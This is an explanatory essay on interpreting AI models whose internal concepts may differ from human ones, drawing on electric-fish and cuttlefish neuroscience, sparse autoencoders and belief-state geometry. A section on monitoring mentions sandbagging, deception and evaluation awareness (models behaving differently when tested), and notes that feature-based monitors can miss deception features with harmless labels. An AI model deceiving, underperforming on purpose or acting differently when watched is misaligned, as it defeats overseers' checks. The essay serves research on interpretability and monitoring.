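# Interpreting AI models whose internal concepts may differ from ours, with methods from the study of unfamiliar nervous systems

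## What it means to read human concepts into another system

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. Most of it looks for concepts that people already have. A researcher asks where a language model represents refusal, French grammar, or the city of Paris, then searches the network's internal numbers for a pattern that correlates with it. The search often succeeds, but it can also lead to concept projection, in which the observer describes a system in the observer's own categories without testing whether the system uses them. Neuroscientists know this error from their work on animals.

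Neuroscientists who study fish that sense electric fields cannot check their guesses against their own experience, and the fish cannot tell them whether they are right. These researchers have had to find other checks, some of which may also work for AI models.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network holds a list of numbers, called the activation. In Gemma-2-9b, an openly available model, the activation at one layer has 3,584 numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which have a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

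One number from that list rarely means much by itself, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore split activations into components called features, which are often directions in the space of possible activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *DECODE*, a study of how well automatic descriptions fit such features. One feature is active on words like "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another on misspellings like "freind" and "recieve". A representation is an internal pattern that reliably tracks something and that later computation uses, so the mathematics feature represents mathematics only if later layers use it.

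A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen, labelled property from a model's activations. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher collects words tagged as nouns or verbs, records the model's activations for each, and fits a classifier to tell nouns from verbs. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that finds structure in a model's activations without labels, leaving people to interpret that structure afterward. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small, with a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. The SAE that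 Kim and colleagues examined turns each 3,584-number activation from Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features, and typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input. A common measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which runs from 0 (no better than guessing the mean) to 1 (a perfect copy).

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state to see what changes downstream. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that drops its advice as soon as the patient objects. A researcher writes pairs of statements, one that sticks to an assessment and one that abandons it to please the user. The researcher then subtracts the second statement's activations from the first's and averages the result across pairs. Adding this average difference to the residual stream while the chatbot writes should make it keep to its advice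 more often.

### Where the observer's categories enter

Human concepts can enter before the search, through the choice of labels, because a probe finds only what its labels mark. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many other methods also depend on concepts chosen in advance. Concept activation vectors start from a concept that the user defines. Network Dissection compares the units of an image network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. Persona vectors start from a written description of a character trait.

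Suppose a model groups animals by whether they appear in children's stories, and a researcher trains a probe for "mammal". Most animals in children's stories are mammals, so the probe would do well, and the researcher would report a mammal representation that the model does not have. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes a test that guards against this error. Under this test, part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. The mammal probe would meet the first condition, but a probe alone cannot test the second because it does not change the model.

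Human categories also enter after the search, when someone names the features it found. An SAE produces too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers show a language model some text on which a feature is active and ask for a short description. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this procedure on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the weights with random numbers and training SAEs on the result. In many settings, and most clearly in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained versions. The descriptions were true of the random networks' features, which tended to be active on one or a few particular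 tokens and so were easy to describe. Features in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Because the random networks had learned nothing, a good score is weak evidence that a model has learned the concept described.

A related problem is that people can give the same label to features that differ. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features from two small models that experts had annotated by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, since the features come from different layers of different models. But the label also hid differences that the experts recorded in their notes. One "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra, for example, and another in scientific text.

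Researchers cannot label some features. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers each judged roughly a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384. It classed between 45% and 51% as well explained and put most of the rest, over 7,000 in each session, in a category for features with no coherent pattern. Those totals are rough, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a more careful reference set. Kim and colleagues attribute the patternless features to the SAE, which is probably right for most of them, but a concept unfamiliar to us would also end up in this category.

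Even the terminology can favor human concepts. Barez and colleagues accept that a concept may have no natural human description and call such concepts underexplored, but they reserve the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

### Four kinds of divergence

A model's concepts could differ from human ones in at least four ways, and the differences are not equally deep.

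- It could group familiar things differently. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English speakers can say "blue" for both.
- It could use an unfamiliar method for a familiar task. A cash register adds prices, as a shopkeeper does, but it may do so in binary.
- It could have a new concept that people can learn. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that makes distant words more likely to share some detail of spelling. Nobody has a word for this, but anyone can follow the description.
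- It could have a concept that people cannot express. Here Pierucci and colleagues imagine that apparently unrelated inputs all push a model towards one region of its activation space, and that no property anyone can state explains which inputs do so.

Each AI case in later sections belongs to one of these kinds. The distinction matters because the first three kinds end in a description that people can understand.

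### The framework of Pierucci and colleagues

Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. They call the members of the remainder, X = M \ H, xeno-representations.

A lot depends on what "available" means. In some places they treat a concept as unavailable when no adequate human concept exists, and in others when humans are incapable of representing it. For Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" became a human concept only recently. By that standard H grows, and a concept that one person learns from a model moves out of X. Only the fourth kind of divergence would stay in X permanently.

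The more useful part of the framework is its distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. They can identify a representation without interpreting it, and can refer to it by a catalogue number or a set of coordinates until they do.

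A candidate for X has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

The second criterion is harder to meet than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two problems. The first is that if a researcher edits a feature and puts the SAE's rebuilt activation back into the model, the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, and that loss may cause the effect. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the change to the original activation, x′ = x + D(f′ − f), where f and f′ are the feature lists before and after the edit and D is the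 SAE's decoder. The second is that an edit can change the answer through a route the model did not use before, which reveals little about how the model normally works. Pierucci and colleagues also ask for controls, including random directions of matched size and a fresh set of data for the final test.

The third criterion is the weakest, because a poor label may only reflect a mistake by the labeller. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one researcher marked "missing" as an inadequate description of a feature after finding few matches in the text. On a closer look, the pattern was there in paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

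There is also some evidence that good candidates will be scarce. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAE features that reappear when researchers repeat the training received clearly better descriptions than features that do not. So the features that are hardest to describe often fail the first criterion. That is a tendency across many features, though, and X would need only a few exceptions.

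### Does counting show that X has members?

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that some properties of a model's internal states have no finite description if the set of possible states, Z, is infinite. Any property of those states, such as "the refusal direction is above a threshold", picks out a subset of Z, so the possible properties are all the subsets of Z. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of them, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, so there are more properties than descriptions.

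The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to a thermostat. If the temperatures a thermostat can register are treated as a continuum, they also have uncountably many subsets, nearly all of them indescribable. The thermostat uses only one, "below 19 degrees". Pierucci and colleagues grant that their argument concerns possible properties, and that which of them a trained model uses is an empirical question.

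The argument is weaker still for real networks. A network with finitely many weights, stored at finite precision, is a finite description of everything it computes. The weights, together with a rule for reading off an internal variable, specify the distinction that variable represents. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as description, so every distinction such a network computes is describable in their sense. There may still be no description of it that a person can understand, but Cantor's theorem is irrelevant to that question.

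The finite version of their argument comes closer to the real difficulty. With N possible states there are 2^N properties, and each can in principle be described by a list of states. If a computer stores each of Gemma's 3,584 numbers in 16 bits, N is 2^57,344, and an arbitrary property would need a description about N bits long, so there are too few short descriptions to cover every property. But a trained network's properties are not arbitrary, and we can lack a short label for a property without lacking the concepts to describe it. For example, the experts who wrote "plural nouns" 101 times could tell some of those features apart by adding a few ordinary words.

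### The case for large overlap

There is good reason to expect X to be small in language models, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote and are then trained further on human instructions and ratings. Human categories are among the strongest regularities in that material, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect "substantial overlap".

Some researchers assume that a network must develop human concepts to do human tasks, but Freiesleben doubts this because a task usually allows several strategies. For example, a network can tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also argues that training on human text doesn't guarantee human concepts. It cites reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from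 rewards, as a source of evidence that the two can diverge. Similarity between separately trained models wouldn't show that their concepts are human, since two models could share a distinction that people lack.

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models. This could be because models contain little else, or because researchers mostly search for familiar concepts. The published record cannot settle which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers have to start from structure in the model and name it later.

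### Neuroscience methods and the monitoring of models

Biologists already work in that order. TweetyBERT, a network trained on recordings of canary song, learned notes, syllables and phrases without human labels. Several groups want to bring more of neuroscience into interpretability. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) propose using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are what a system computes, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry it out. They use a cash register as an example. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make eight proposals, one of which is to use neuroscience methods for interpretability to verify that AI systems work as intended.

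That kind of verification currently relies on categories people defined in advance, such as deception, power seeking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A monitor may run a probe for malicious intent, or raise an alarm when certain SAE features activate. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception and declares the model safer. The team could have missed features that contribute to deception but have harmless-looking labels.

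Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a real example of a category that may not fit. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and having an internal representation of the difference that researchers can steer are partly independent. This would be a different grouping of familiar things, the mildest of the four kinds. Even so, a probe for "the model knows this is a test" could accurately track detection without revealing whether the model will behave differently.

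## Electric fish: tracing a behaviour through a sense people lack

Glass knifefish (*Eigenmannia*) live in South American rivers and find their way at night using electricity. An organ along the body and tail produces a weak electric field that alternates a few hundred times a second, and receptors all over the skin detect how nearby objects distort it. People have no such sense, yet one of the knifefish's electrical behaviours was among the first complex vertebrate behaviours whose whole neural circuit biologists worked out.

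Each fish normally keeps its electric field at a very steady frequency. When two fish meet and their frequencies differ by only a few hertz (cycles per second), the fields interfere with each other and both fish become worse at locating objects. The fish with the higher frequency then raises it, and the other lowers its own. Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda described this behaviour in 1963, and Theodore Bullock and colleagues later named it the jamming avoidance response.

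### An obvious explanation that was wrong

To shift in the right direction, a fish has to know whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own. An engineer would probably guess that it compares the neighbour's signal with an internal clock. The fish has such a clock in its pacemaker nucleus, a cluster of hindbrain neurons that triggers every discharge. The guess is also biologically plausible because *Gnathonemus*, an African electric fish, sends a copy of each discharge command to the sensory parts of its brain, and so can tell its own discharges from those of other fish.

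Researchers can't test this guess by watching an ordinary fish, because its pacemaker and electric field always have the same frequency. Walter Heiligenberg and colleagues separated the two by giving the fish curare, a drug that silences the electric organ but leaves the pacemaker running. They then used electrodes to supply one signal in place of the fish's own discharge and another in place of a neighbour's.

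Suppose the pacemaker runs at 400 Hz, the replacement signal at 410 Hz and the artificial neighbour at 406 Hz. A fish that used its pacemaker as the reference would find the neighbour 6 Hz higher and lower its own frequency. A fish that relied on its skin would take 410 Hz as its own frequency, find the neighbour 4 Hz lower and raise its frequency. Kawasaki (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response*, reports that the response depended only on the two external signals, regardless of the pacemaker's activity. The fish must therefore use the mixture of signals at its skin to determine whether to raise or lower its frequency.

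### How the fish tells higher from lower

Take a fish discharging at 400 Hz with a neighbour at 404 Hz. At one patch of skin, A, the neighbour's signal arrives at 20% of the strength of the fish's own. At another patch, B, it hardly arrives at all. The two waves drift in and out of step four times a second. If θ is the angle by which the neighbour's wave is ahead of the fish's own, the combined wave at A has approximately

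amplitude = 1 + 0.2 cos θ

phase = 0.2 sin θ

The phase is in radians, and a positive value means the wave at A arrives early. B is the reference, with a constant amplitude of 1 and phase of 0. At 400 Hz, 0.2 radians is about 80 microseconds. The wave from a neighbour at 396 Hz falls behind instead of pulling ahead, so θ decreases over time. This flips the sign of sin θ but leaves cos θ unchanged.

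| Time | Amplitude at A | Timing at A relative to B, neighbour at 404 Hz | Timing at A relative to B, neighbour at 396 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.2 (highest) | in step | in step |
| 62.5 ms | 1.0, falling | 80 µs early | 80 µs late |
| 125 ms | 0.8 (lowest) | in step | in step |
| 187.5 ms | 1.0, rising | 80 µs late | 80 µs early |

The fish needs both amplitude and timing to distinguish the two neighbours. The amplitude follows the same course for both, and in both cases the timing swings from early to late and back four times a second. If the wave at A is early while its amplitude falls, the neighbour's frequency is higher, and the fish should lower its own. If the wave is early while its amplitude rises, the neighbour's frequency is lower.

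Heiligenberg and Bastian (1980), in *The control of Eigenmannia's pacemaker by distributed evaluation of electroreceptive afferences*, describe this geometrically. On a graph with amplitude on the vertical axis and lateness on the horizontal axis, the signal at A traces a circle, counterclockwise if the neighbour's frequency is higher and clockwise if it is lower. The direction of rotation determines which way the fish shifts its own frequency. They tested the fish with computer-generated patterns of amplitude and timing, many of which never occur in nature, and stimulated different parts of the body separately.

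An account this exact predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For instance, a fish should respond to the right pattern of modulation even when no signal is jamming it, and *Behavioral responses to jamming and phantom jamming stimuli* (Carlson and Kawasaki, 2007) describes such responses. In groups of three or more fish, the fields can combine to produce a slow fluctuation even if no two frequencies are close enough for ordinary jamming. *Beyond the jamming avoidance response* describes an experiment simulating this with two artificial signals. The fish shifted their frequency in the direction predicted by a simple mathematical rule in 99% of trials.

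But the fish doesn't know which patch of skin is the clean one. If the neighbour moves so that its signal reaches B at 20% and A at only 5%, the timing of A relative to B reverses, and patch A now gives the wrong result. Kawasaki explains that the fish adds up the results from its whole body, giving more weight to patches where the amplitude varies more.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Let the neighbour's signal have relative strength a at A and b at B. Each patch's vote is its amplitude swing times its timing swing relative to the other patch, with correct votes positive. A's vote is a(a − b) and B's is b(b − a), so the total is (a − b)², which is never negative. In the example, A's vote is −0.0075 and B's is +0.03, so the total is positive, which is correct. The total is zero only if both patches receive the neighbour's signal equally, which leaves no timing difference between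 them. Experimenters who removed the timing differences between body areas abolished the response.

This may not be the fish's only method. If experimenters send both signals through the same pair of electrodes, the fish no longer responds to pure sine waves, but it can still respond to signals with overtones like those in natural discharges. So even when a well-tested algorithm is correct, the animal may have others.

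### From the skin to the electric organ

Biologists then looked for these steps in the nervous system. T-type receptors in the skin fire one impulse per cycle, at a fixed point in the wave, so their impulses carry timing. P-type receptors fire more often when the signal is stronger, so their firing rate carries amplitude. Both project to the electrosensory lateral line lobe in the hindbrain, where separate groups of cells process timing and amplitude. Some amplitude cells respond to rises in amplitude and others to falls.

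The two streams meet in a layered part of the midbrain, the torus semicircularis. Small cells in its sixth layer compare A with B by comparing when impulses arrive from two places on the skin. Cells in other layers combine the result with amplitude, and here researchers find the first neurons that respond selectively to a neighbour with a higher or a lower frequency. Their output goes to the nucleus electrosensorius, which pools signals from across the body, and then to the prepacemaker nuclei, which speed up or slow down the pacemaker. Pooling also lets the fish detect timing differences of less than half a microsecond, even though the timing of impulses from a single T-type receptor varies by about 30 microseconds.

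Neurons respond to different things at different stages of the pathway. A neuron in the torus may respond more to a neighbour with a higher frequency than the fish's own at one angle, and more to one with a lower frequency at another, so a researcher who tested only one angle would mislabel it. In the nucleus electrosensorius, the preference no longer reverses with angle, but some neurons still respond more to certain lower-frequency neighbours than to certain higher-frequency ones. A single neuron's firing shows whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower only in the prepacemaker nucleus. By that stage, the firing is closer to a command to change the fish's own frequency than to a description of the neighbour.

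Finding such neurons in a fish shows that its brain carries the information, but not that the fish uses it to avoid jamming. *Sternopygus*, a relative of *Eigenmannia*, can learn to tell higher signals from lower ones and has neurons selective for the difference. But it has no jamming avoidance response, and stimulating its nucleus electrosensorius doesn't change its frequency.

*Gymnarchus*, an African fish that evolved its electric sense separately, does have the response. Kawasaki found that it follows the same rules as *Eigenmannia* and also ignores its pacemaker, even though it belongs to the same family as *Gnathonemus*. However, it compares timings in the hindbrain, while *Eigenmannia* does so in the midbrain. Researchers who knew the algorithm in one species could look for the same computation in the other, but could not infer which part of the brain performed it.

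### The method, and a name that may not fit

This approach is typical of neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. Researchers start with something the animal does naturally, so they know its nervous system solves the problem they are studying. They choose stimuli by the properties the animal senses, here the amplitude and timing of the signal at points on the skin, rather than by categories such as "rival" or "obstacle". Then they trace the signal stage by stage, checking each one against the behaviour. *Eigenmannia* suits this well because the response continues in an immobilised fish, so researchers can record from single neurons while it happens.

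The name "jamming avoidance" still reflects a human assumption about the behaviour's purpose, and the evidence for that purpose is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. Kramer (1987), in *The Sexually Dimorphic Jamming Avoidance Response in the Electric Fish Eigenmannia*, tested 14 fish and found that none responded in a way close to ideal for avoiding jamming. Adult females lowered their frequency by at least 3 Hz when the signal was above their own, but barely reacted when it was below. Large males hardly shifted their frequency, though they did produce rapid frequency changes seen in fish about to attack. Some juveniles raised their frequency past a slightly higher signal, which made the jamming worse before it got better. Kramer considers a role in social communication instead.

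Field recordings raise similar doubts. According to *Electrosensory interference in naturally occurring aggregates* (2005), wild *Eigenmannia* apparently don't maximise the frequency differences between them. In *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes*, Fortune, Andanar and colleagues (2020) placed grids of electrodes in Brazilian streams and tracked each fish's frequency and position. Laboratory work suggests that nearby fish should shift their frequencies apart if they differ by less than about 10 Hz. Yet 294 of 1,119 pairs of surface-dwelling fish differed by less than 10 Hz on average over a whole recording session, and 142 of those differed by less than 5 Hz. The same was true of 18 pairs of blind cavefish. Pairs this close in frequency were often within 50 cm of each other.

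The surface fish had frequencies between 300 and 436 Hz. By a rough calculation, if frequencies were scattered evenly over that range, about 14% of pairs would be within 10 Hz of each other by chance. The recorded share was 26%. Real frequencies are less evenly scattered, which raises the chance figure, but there is no sign here that the fish keep their frequencies apart.

Fortune and colleagues suggest several explanations. Social signals may override the response, or fish may jam each other on purpose. The surface fish were feeding at the time, so jamming can't have disabled them completely. They may have found prey with a different set of receptors that detect the weak fields of other animals. Wild fish can also swim apart, unlike laboratory fish, which usually sit in tubes.

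The account of how the fish tells higher from lower still holds, because it rests on interventions. So researchers can get a mechanism right and still misjudge what it is for. Someone who names a feature in a language model after its apparent purpose, such as "deception", takes the same risk.

### Deriving what a transformer should represent

The fish researchers knew what to look for in the brain because they could calculate how two electric waves combine at the skin. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained the models on sequences from a process they had chosen, calculated what an ideal predictor of those sequences would have to track, and looked for it in the activations.

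The sequences came from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between hidden states, with fixed probabilities, and emits a token at each move. One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer sees only the tokens and so can at best assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities is a belief state, written η, and the observer updates it after each token x by Bayes' rule:

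η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

If an observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1, the process was either at the fixed 1 or at the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the random bit comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the observer then sees a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next.

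After "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it was before the observer had seen anything, but the belief state is different. The next token will now reveal the exact position in the cycle, which the first token of a sequence can't do. A model that discarded this difference would make worse predictions later. So even training a model only to predict the next token favours keeping distinctions that don't affect its next prediction.

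Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3 for their main experiment. It has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Plotting the belief states for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because each new token changes the belief state by one of the same few updates.

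Researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its final-layer activations, each a vector of 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the activation and b is the belief state calculated for the same input. The fitted points reproduced the fractal that the belief states form.

A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

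The regression is a kind of probe, but its labels come from the mathematics of the task instead of a list of human concepts. Hardly anyone searching the activations for familiar concepts would have looked for this fractal. It is a new concept that people can learn. Nobody has a word for a particular point in it, but the update rule gives each point an exact meaning.

Mess3 can't show whether the transformer tracks belief states or only next-token predictions, because the two have much the same geometry. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match),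 but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, so searching one layer at a time would have missed it.

Unlike the fish researchers, Shai and colleagues didn't intervene, so they showed that the belief states are present in the activations but not that the transformer uses them to update its beliefs. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing belief states linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation. But they also cite work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different architecture. That is some evidence that trained networks tend to arrive at this geometry, much as *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia* arrived at the same rules.

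### Where the approach stops

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and nobody knows the process that generates natural text, so researchers can't calculate the belief states they would fit the activations to. Shai and colleagues add that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would therefore have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what the model would discard. The theory also describes ideal predictors, and language models aren't ideal.

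Shai and colleagues still expect fractal-like structure in language models, but anyone who found it would have no calculated pattern to compare it with.

The method may work better on narrower problems. The fish researchers needed a theory of only two overlapping waves. In a board game such as Othello, the rules are known and the belief state is the position on the board, so researchers can also say in advance what a good predictor should track.

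## Cuttlefish camouflage: replacing human categories with measured ones

Nobody can calculate what a cuttlefish should look like on a bed of gravel, the way researchers could calculate the signals at a knifefish's skin. A cuttlefish matches its surroundings by sight, using muscles in its skin to pull open tiny sacs of pigment called chromatophores. It has up to several million of them, and one or a few motor neurons in the brain control each one. At first, biologists sorted the resulting patterns by eye.

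### Three categories judged by eye

The usual scheme sorted cuttlefish camouflage into three categories. A uniform cuttlefish is evenly coloured with little contrast, as on sand. A mottled one has small light and dark patches, as on pebbles. A disruptive one has large, contrasting blocks that break up its outline, as among rocks and shells.

Taniguchi, Gagnon and colleagues (2015), in *Cuttlefish Sepia officinalis Preferentially Respond to Bottom Rather than Side Stimuli*, applied this scheme to young cuttlefish in a tank whose floor and walls could show plain grey, television static or one of three sizes of checkerboard. They classified each photograph of an animal by hand as one category or a mixture of two, in steps of 25%. Scores averaged 93% mottled for animals above the small checkerboard, and 42% disruptive, 33% mottled and 25% uniform for those above the large one.

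The researchers wanted to know whether cuttlefish respond more to the floor or to the walls, and any consistent scheme was enough for that. They acknowledged that theirs limited the range of responses it could record. For example, it could not record a pattern with elements of all three categories. Since the three percentages had to add up to 100, it also described every pattern with only two independent numbers.

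*The dynamics of pattern matching in camouflaging cuttlefish* (Woo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that camouflage evolved to exploit the way observers group what they see. This is another reason to distrust sorting cuttlefish patterns by eye, since people who do so rely on the kind of perception that the patterns evolved to fool.

### Letting the data set the number of dimensions

Woo and colleagues filmed cuttlefish on printed fabric and collected more than 200,000 images of one animal from 27 hours of video. They passed each image through VGG-19, an image-recognition network, and used 512 numbers from one of its inner layers to describe the skin's texture.

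Many of these numbers rise and fall together, so the skin varies in fewer than 512 independent ways. The researchers estimated how many with parallel analysis. This method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images differ most, then the perpendicular direction in which they differ most, and so on. The researchers then shuffled each of the 512 numbers separately among the images, which destroyed any relation between the numbers, and repeated the analysis. They counted a direction only if it explained significantly more variation than the shuffled data would by chance. About 59 directions met this test. The method often gives too low a figure above 20 dimensions, so the true number may be higher.

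That is the number of ways the skin varies, and the animal may not use all of them to match its surroundings. Woo and colleagues compared skin with background for 30 natural images. In each of three animals, only the first two or three directions correlated significantly, and these covered about 36% of the variation. But a detailed description of the background's texture predicted the skin better than simple measures such as contrast did, so the animals probably respond to more than a couple of simple properties.

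Starting from measurements can also lead to a simple description. In *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans* (2008), Stephens and colleagues measured the curve of a worm's body instead of naming its postures, and found that four dimensions accounted for about 95% of the variation in its shape.

### How coarse sampling produces categories

Experiments with checkerboards had seemed to support the idea that cuttlefish have a few distinct skin patterns. Woo and colleagues first used squares of widely spaced sizes, from 0.04 to 20 cm, and the skin patterns fell into a few clusters, as others had reported. When they added 16 sizes in the middle of the range, the gaps between the clusters filled in. The skin changed gradually as the squares grew, most clearly between about 0.3 and 1.25 cm.

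So the distinct clusters came from the choice of checkerboards. Someone who photographed only people aged 5, 30 and 80 could similarly conclude that people come in three kinds. "Mottled" and "disruptive" are still useful names for parts of the series, but the cuttlefish's patterns have no boundary where the observer drew one. This was partly visible in the hand-sorted data, where the average share of mottling fell from 93% to 64% to 33% over the three checkerboards.

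### Chromatophore groups that come apart

Biologists had also described camouflage as a combination of fixed components, such as a square on the animal's back. To test this, Woo and colleagues changed the background while tracking about 60,000 chromatophores with 17 high-resolution cameras. An algorithm sorted chromatophores that expanded and shrank together into about 32 groups. These didn't match the components that people had marked by hand on still images. The left half of the square, which looks like a single feature, contained two intermingled groups of 1,736 and 3,903 chromatophores that behaved differently.

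The groups also changed from one occasion to the next. One animal responded twice to the same change of background, taking about 87 seconds each time, and the two transitions looked alike to the naked eye. But 1,123 chromatophores that acted as one group in the first transition belonged to about 15 groups in the second.

The same analysis found more stable groups in blanching, in which a threatened cuttlefish turns pale. Groups carried over better from one blanching episode to another than they did in camouflage, although with three animals for each behaviour the difference was only just significant (P = 0.0475). The skin also took a more direct path when blanching than during camouflage. The algorithm can therefore find stable groups, so their absence in camouflage reflects how camouflage works and is not just a product of the method.

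Measurement also showed how a cuttlefish arrives at a pattern, which sorting finished patterns into categories could not have done. Earlier experiments had suggested that the animal selects a pattern and produces it without feedback. Woo and colleagues found that the skin changes in bursts separated by pauses. Every burst should run parallel to the straight line from the first pattern to the last if the animal sets its course once, but each should head from the current pattern towards the last if it corrects itself along the way. Across 85 transitions, the bursts fitted the second prediction, and the pauses became longer and more numerous as the skin approached the final pattern. The animal must have some information about its current pattern, but it isn't known whether this comes from its eyes, from sensors in the skin or from a copy of its own motor commands.

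The methods still relied on some human input. VGG-19 learned to recognise objects from photographs that people had labelled, and Woo and colleagues chose which of its layers to use partly because of experiments on how people perceive texture. The count of 59 dimensions depends on the network's description of the skin much more than the regrouping of chromatophores does, because the regrouping algorithm worked from the measured sizes of the pigment sacs. However, people had labelled example images to train the program that detects chromatophores, and it could reliably detect only the dark ones.

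### Do the same features come back?

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as with the chromatophore groups, people choose the settings and an algorithm finds the components, so the components could be part of the model or products of the method.

If an SAE finds the units a model really uses, training it twice should give the same units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When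 they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have known about the first feature.

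An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier tests used smaller SAEs of an older type, which used a penalty to keep most features at zero. The newer TopK type keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between seeds with the older type. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs of the older type had almost no unstable features but recovered about 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features.

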